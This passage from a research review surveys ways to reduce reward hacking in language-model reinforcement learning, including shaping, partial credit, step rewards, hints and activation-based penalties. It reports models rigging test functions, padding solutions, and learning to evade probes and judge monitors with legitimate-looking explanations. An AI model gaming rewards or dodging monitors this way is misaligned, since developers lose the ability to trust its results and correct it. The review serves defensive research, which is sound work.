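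Other experiments favour easier data, partly because researchers define "hard" differently. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* classes a problem as hard if the model fails all eight initial attempts. Training on the easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full dataset. The hardest examples in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* were useful because the model could still occasionally solve many of them.

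A mixture may not require a sacrifice if it includes intermediate steps. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used an artificial task with adjustable difficulty, set to a level where the model initially earned no reward. Adding examples of intermediate difficulty helped, but adding much easier ones did not. An equal mixture of four levels also helped, so the experimenters did not have to identify the useful level in advance. If the scarcity explanation is right, intermediate problems are also the most likely to protect against exploitation, because they supply honest reward and help the model earn more of it on harder problems later.

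These studies of the drawbacks of easier problems compare runs in which the model learns the intended task. When a loophole is open, training on hard problems may teach the model very little about solving them. Phi could legitimately solve only 1.2% of the LeetCode test problems after training on medium and hard problems with the loophole, compared with 15.2% after training without it. Wong and colleagues found that even models that learned to exploit scored about 4 percentage points higher on the hard test problems if they had trained on the easiest set instead of the hardest. The benefits of easier problems are therefore most likely to outweigh the drawbacks when the developer cannot close the loophole or stop the run before exploitation takes over.

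## Extra training signals that favour the intended solution

A developer who wants to keep the hard problems can add an *auxiliary signal*, which is a reward, penalty or loss term that steers what the model learns. Some signals make the intended solution easier to learn, including partial credit, rewards for individual steps, hints and demonstrations. Others make the shortcut less rewarding without making the intended solution easier, by penalising the shortcut or giving less weight to the examples it solves. Both kinds can reduce exploitation, but only the first is meant to narrow the difficulty gap by making intended solutions more common.

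### Potential-based reward shaping

Extra reward for progress, which researchers call *reward shaping*, can easily create a new exploit. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions that ends at a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because its designers rewarded progress but did not penalise riding away. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example of a soccer robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball,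 where the bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now costs an extra 3. Going forward and back costs 2 in total, exactly as it did before shaping. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses along any route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so detours earn nothing.

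Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other kind guarantees this without further knowledge of the environment.

An exploit that is optimal under the original reward also remains optimal after potential-based shaping, but shaping can change how soon the learner finds each behaviour. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for a common family of algorithms that estimate the value of each action, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates. A good potential therefore helps the learner find the intended solution sooner, while a poor one can slow learning.

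Potential-based shaping has no effect in the simplest form of GRPO, which gives each response a single total score. All responses to a problem start from the same prompt. If every finished response also has the same potential, as the theorem requires, shaping adds the same amount to every total, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group average. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

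### Partial credit for finished answers

Partial credit for a finished program falls outside the theorem, because it gives some end states more reward than others. Wong and colleagues tested partial credit in their LeetCode environment by awarding the 3.0 points for correctness in proportion to the number of tests passed. Exploitation took over slightly later than with all-or-nothing rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. The final level of exploitation was almost the same, and the models were only slightly better at solving the problems.

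The small delay came after the first exploit, which the model found no later with partial credit than without it. With partial credit, the first 50 exploits in a run had a lower average advantage. Wong and colleagues attribute this to a higher average reward within each group, but a higher average alone would not lower the advantage. Suppose one rollout exploits the tests and earns 3.5 while the other 15 fail. The exploit's advantage is 3.87 whether every failure earns 0.5 or partial credit raises them all to 2.0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The advantage falls only if the failures earn different rewards. If five pass no tests, five pass half and five pass 90%, it drops to 1.3.

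Partial credit therefore weakened the reinforcement of early exploits without making either solution much easier or harder. The exploit still earned the full reward, more than a partly correct program. In two runs, one of them without the loophole, dense rewards also caused responses to grow until all of them reached the length limit.

Partial credit can be easier to exploit when a language model awards it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and science questions with a list of criteria for each answer. It measures exploitation as the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. A stronger verifier reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

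### Rewards for individual steps

Step-level rewards work well when they are exact. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and a program could compute exactly which of them determined the decision. The true score combined the share of cited features that mattered with the share of features that mattered the model cited. Training directly on this score for 150 steps raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on policies the model had not seen.

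They then trained on a flawed version of the reward that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The flawed reward reached 0.940, but the true score fell to 0.667 because the model had learned to cite extra features. If three features determine a decision and the model cites them plus five others, the flawed reward stays at its maximum while the true score falls from 1 to about 0.55. This exploit was easy to find because the model already cited features in every answer and only had to cite more.

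When only the correct decision was rewarded, the true score ended at 0.714. Almost every rollout contained the correct decision, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. The flawed step-level reward was therefore worse than a reward that provided almost no learning signal. Arunkumar and colleagues found harm in all ten replication runs, though its size varied.

The way an algorithm combines step rewards matters as well. In mathematics, developers often train a *process reward model* to score each step of a solution. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that adding up these scores taught models to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. They replaced the sum with the minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

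$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Here is an invented example of a solution that starts with two sensible thoughts and then goes wrong:

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thought | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Second thought | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Doubtful calculation | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
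| Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The sum reinforces the thoughts and discourages the calculations, so the model learns to stop after thinking, whereas the minimum discourages the whole failed attempt. Training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Models trained with the minimum performed about as well as models trained on verifiable rewards, in 30% of the steps.

Taking the minimum leaves the problems as hard as before, and a model can still be rewarded without answering them. In the example, a response with only the two thoughts would have a minimum of 0.8. Cheng and colleagues also saw models exploit the scoring by writing a single step or none. They got their best model by adding a small proportion (10%) of verifiable rewards, which tied some of the training to the final answer.

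Rewards that depend on the number of steps are a common source of such exploits. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into many trivial steps when the reward included the average step score. If a solution has one mistake in five steps, 80% of its steps are correct, and adding 15 correct but trivial steps raises this to 95%. When the method divided the reward by the number of steps, models put the entire solution into one step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states more generally that every component added to a reward gives the model something else to exploit.

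Removing the extra reward later in training can limit the damage. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model learned to edit videos with software tools, and a step reward encouraged useful habits such as inspecting the footage. With a constant weight on this reward, the model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. After update 30, the step reward rose while the reward for the finished task fell. When the researchers instead reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, the average score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on the final result alone. On a fourth type, the improvement over the untrained model was 0.141 instead of 0.050. This schedule is promising because the model keeps what it learned from the step reward but can no longer increase its total reward by exploiting it.

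Another option is a signal that can only reduce the reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewarded coding agents for repeatedly fixing and retesting their work, but an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. The paper added a penalty of 1 for such empty actions, with no reward for avoiding them, and reports that this prevents most of the common exploits. The penalty makes those exploits less rewarding, but only the original step reward makes the task easier.

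### Hints and warm starts

Hints can increase the solve rate directly. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, Fu (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on visual mathematics problems that it solved in 3.6% of rollouts. At the start, 85–97% of its groups of four rollouts contained no correct answer, so ordinary GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. In a check before training, showing the model the first half of a solution raised its accuracy from 7.2% to 34.4%. Fu gave such hints in most rollouts at first, gradually made them rarer, and removed them after 300 of the 500 training steps.

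The model trained with hints solved 51.4% of hard problems outside the training set, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO. Adding a loss term for imitating the hints made no clear difference, so the benefit came from practising on partly solved problems. Fu tested whether guessing or rewards for formatting could explain the gains and rejected both. However, each method had only one training run, and the environment had no planted loophole.

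The experiment therefore shows that hints can narrow the gap, but not that they reduce exploitation. In the two-strategy model, if the hints stayed in place, raising the solve rate from 7.2% to 34.4% would delay a fully reliable exploit by a factor of about 1.4. But a hint that contains the final answer is a loophole, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments with leaked answers.

Fu's measurements also show that a badly measured solve rate can exaggerate the gap. On the full set of problems, the untrained model's responses scored 3.5% when the grader required a particular answer format and 43.4% when it judged the same responses by their meaning. A developer who relied on the first figure would try to teach the model mathematics when it mostly needed to learn the format.

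Fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning (a *warm start*) can solve that kind of problem. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) gives examples of reward hacking in models that began reinforcement learning without fine-tuning or from an early fine-tuning checkpoint. In one run, the reward rose while the success rate hardly improved. The researchers say the untrained model followed instructions too poorly to earn much reward. This fits the difficulty account, but the examples do not measure how much a longer warm start reduces exploitation. Demonstrations can also make an exploit easier to find, as the small share of cheating examples did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments.

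Developers can also train on examples of models correcting themselves. The coding model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) sometimes looked up a published fix instead of repairing the software. Its developers collected these cases, rewrote the reasoning so that it kept the original error but explicitly corrected it, and trained on the result. They also screened the environments for loopholes and audited the training, so the effect of the examples is hard to isolate.

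### Penalties and the value of solving

A penalty changes what an exploit earns, but whether it is large enough can depend on the solve rate. In the LeetCode environment, suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time, makes its errors at random, and subtracts 3 from every response it flags. An exploit then earns an average of $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$. If the model solves a share $s$ of the problems and its code always compiles, an honest attempt earns

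$$0.5 + 3s - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.2 + 3s.$$

Wong and colleagues point out that at a solve rate of 35%, honest attempts earn about 1.25, and the penalty makes them the better strategy. At the starting solve rate of 20%, both strategies earn 0.8. The same penalty could therefore work on easier problems and fail on harder ones, so there is reason to combine the two kinds of signal.

Real monitors did worse than simulated monitors with random errors, because models learned which exploits a monitor would miss. When a language model was the judge, exploits more often came with explanations or printed test results that made them look legitimate.

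*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a penalty that requires no detector. During reinforcement learning on coding problems, the model had instructions to act as a programmer, while an extra loss term kept its answers under its default instructions close to those of the original model. The exploit rate fell from 49.8% to almost zero, even under the programmer instructions, and the model kept most of its accuracy gain. A stronger version of the usual KL penalty also reduced exploitation, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

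The researchers suggest that the extra term made the model less likely to try exploits, which gave training fewer chances to reinforce them. If so, the term made the exploit harder to discover without increasing the reward for solving the task or the skill needed to solve it.

### Spectral decoupling

In supervised learning, a penalty can also act on the mechanism behind gradient starvation, in which an easy cue removes the error that would have taught the network a harder one. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed *spectral decoupling* for this purpose in *Gradient Starvation*. It penalises large outputs instead of large weights:

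$$L = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i f_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f_i^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the network's output on example $i$, $y_i$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term always favours a more confident output, so a network can keep reducing its loss by strengthening the easy cue. The second term makes excessive confidence costly. Under their linear approximation of training, Pezeshki and colleagues showed that the remaining error on one example no longer depends on the errors on the others.

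In the two-weight model, this helps only if the cues conflict in some training examples. The model's output in the direction of the correct label is $3w_s + w_c$ when the cues agree and $-3w_s + w_c$ when they conflict. The penalised loss is lowest at the same output size for every example. If even a few examples contain a conflict, the model can reach that size on every example only with $w_s = 0$, which means it no longer uses the shortcut. If the cues never conflict, the penalty affects only their combined output, and the shortcut still supplies nine tenths of it.

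In an experiment with two classes of points, spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary that used both coordinates. The penalty kept the classifier from relying only on the easier coordinate, without making the harder one easier to detect.

Later results show that limiting confidence is not always enough. Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts can dominate linear networks trained with squared error, which also discourages outputs that are too large. The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) uses a second version of the penalty, which has four settings for a two-class task, and in one experiment tunes them directly on the test data. A developer who does not yet know about a shortcut has no such data to tune on.

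### Reweighting examples with a weak model

Another approach gives less weight to examples that a shortcut can solve. The developer first trains a deliberately weak model, which may be very small, see only part of the data or receive only the suspected shortcut as input. The weak model mostly learns the shortcut. One method, *debiased focal loss*, then trains the main model with

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_{b,i})^{\gamma}\log p_{m,i},$$

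where $p_{b,i}$ and $p_{m,i}$ are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct label of example $i$. Here $\gamma$ controls the strength of the reweighting.

Suppose $\gamma = 2$ and the shortcut is right on 99% of examples. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 95% on those examples and 5% on the rest, the 1% of examples that are counterexamples make up about 78% of the total weight. Like spectral decoupling, the method needs some counterexamples, because if the shortcut is always right, it reduces the weight of every example equally.

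Mendelson and Belinkov tested several such methods in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, then tested it on pairs that shared words but in which the first sentence did not imply the second. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 38.9% accuracy on these pairs. Debiased focal loss, with a tiny version of BERT as the weak model, raised this to 75.3%. In a harder group, where the second sentence was a continuous part of the first, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 45.9%.

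They then measured how easily a probe could detect the word overlap from the model's internal activations. The description length of this cue was about 31% of the length without a probe after ordinary fine-tuning, and 21% after debiasing. The shortcut had become easier to extract even though the model relied on it less, and a larger $\gamma$ strengthened the effect.

Reweighting may cause this because it rewards the model for detecting the shortcut. In the example above, the counterexamples have most of the weight, so the shortcut's presence becomes evidence against the label it usually predicts, and the model can use that evidence only if it detects the shortcut.

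More robust models had more extractable shortcuts in six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias, but each comparison included only six to eight models. On one dataset, two methods improved robustness while making word overlap harder to extract, so greater robustness does not always make shortcuts more extractable. The results are still strong evidence that a method can suppress a shortcut without narrowing the gap in extractability. If developers later fine-tune the model on data where the shortcut is useful again, the shortcut may return quickly, though the experiments did not test this.

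### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang developed a penalty for reinforcement learning that uses the model's activations to detect exploits. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations outside programming. One sentence in each pair described taking a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other described doing the task properly. They used 60 pairs to compute the average difference in activations and the other 20 to check it.

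The *shortcut score* of a rollout is how far its activations point in this direction. During training with the loophole, a randomly chosen exploit had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-exploit 97% of the time. Similar scores for verbosity, formality and coding style separated exploits from non-exploits little better than chance.

Their method, *Advantage Modification*, standardises the score within each group of rollouts to give $z_i$, then lowers the reward $r_i$ of rollouts with above-average scores. They tried two versions:

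$$\text{additive:}\quad r_i' = r_i - \alpha\max(z_i,0),$$

$$\text{multiplicative:}\quad r_i' = r_i\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z_i}}\right)\ \text{ if } z_i > 0.$$

GRPO then computes advantages from the modified rewards. According to the paper, the scores come from the last token of the prompt, but rollouts in a group share a prompt, so they would all have the same score. The method could work only if the scores came from the responses.

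The main experiments used $\alpha = 2$, and the table gives the results on LeetCode test problems. Wu and Tang measured exploit rates with access to the test function and solve rates without it.

| Training | Phi exploit rate | Phi solve rate | Llama exploit rate | Llama solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
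| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative version also reduced the exploit rate of Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised its solve rate from 11.5% to 20.1%. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar.

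The formulas explain much of the difference between the versions. If half of a group exploits the tests, a typical exploit has $z = 1$. The additive penalty lowers its reward from 3.5 to 1.5, still above the 0.5 for a failed honest attempt. The multiplicative version lowers it to about −1.6. With $\alpha = 1$, the multiplicative version would lower it only to 0.94, so an exploit would still get a higher reward than a failed honest attempt. Consistent with this, Phi's exploit rate was 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$, and it changed little at higher values.

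At $\alpha = 2$, the multiplicative version gives a negative reward to every successful rollout with an above-average score, including honest ones. If scores are unrelated to correctness, this penalises about half of the honest solutions. Honest solutions still earn more on average than failures, which may be why the method barely affected solve rates in training without the loophole.

Advantage Modification made exploits less rewarding, which let the models keep learning to solve the LeetCode problems. It did not make the problems easier or the rigged test function harder to write. The models' higher solve rates resulted from suppressing the exploit, so they are not evidence that the method first narrowed the difficulty gap.

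Wu and Tang tested one loophole in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and chose $\alpha$ from Phi's results. They found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, but they checked this in models trained without the penalty. A penalty puts pressure on the model to change its activations. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, models trained against a probe first learned exploits that the probe missed, and then their activations shifted in ways that evaded it. Those runs lasted 400 steps, twice as long as Wu and Tang's, so longer training could weaken the method. Wu and Tang acknowledge that, for this loophole, removing the model's access to the tests would be simpler.
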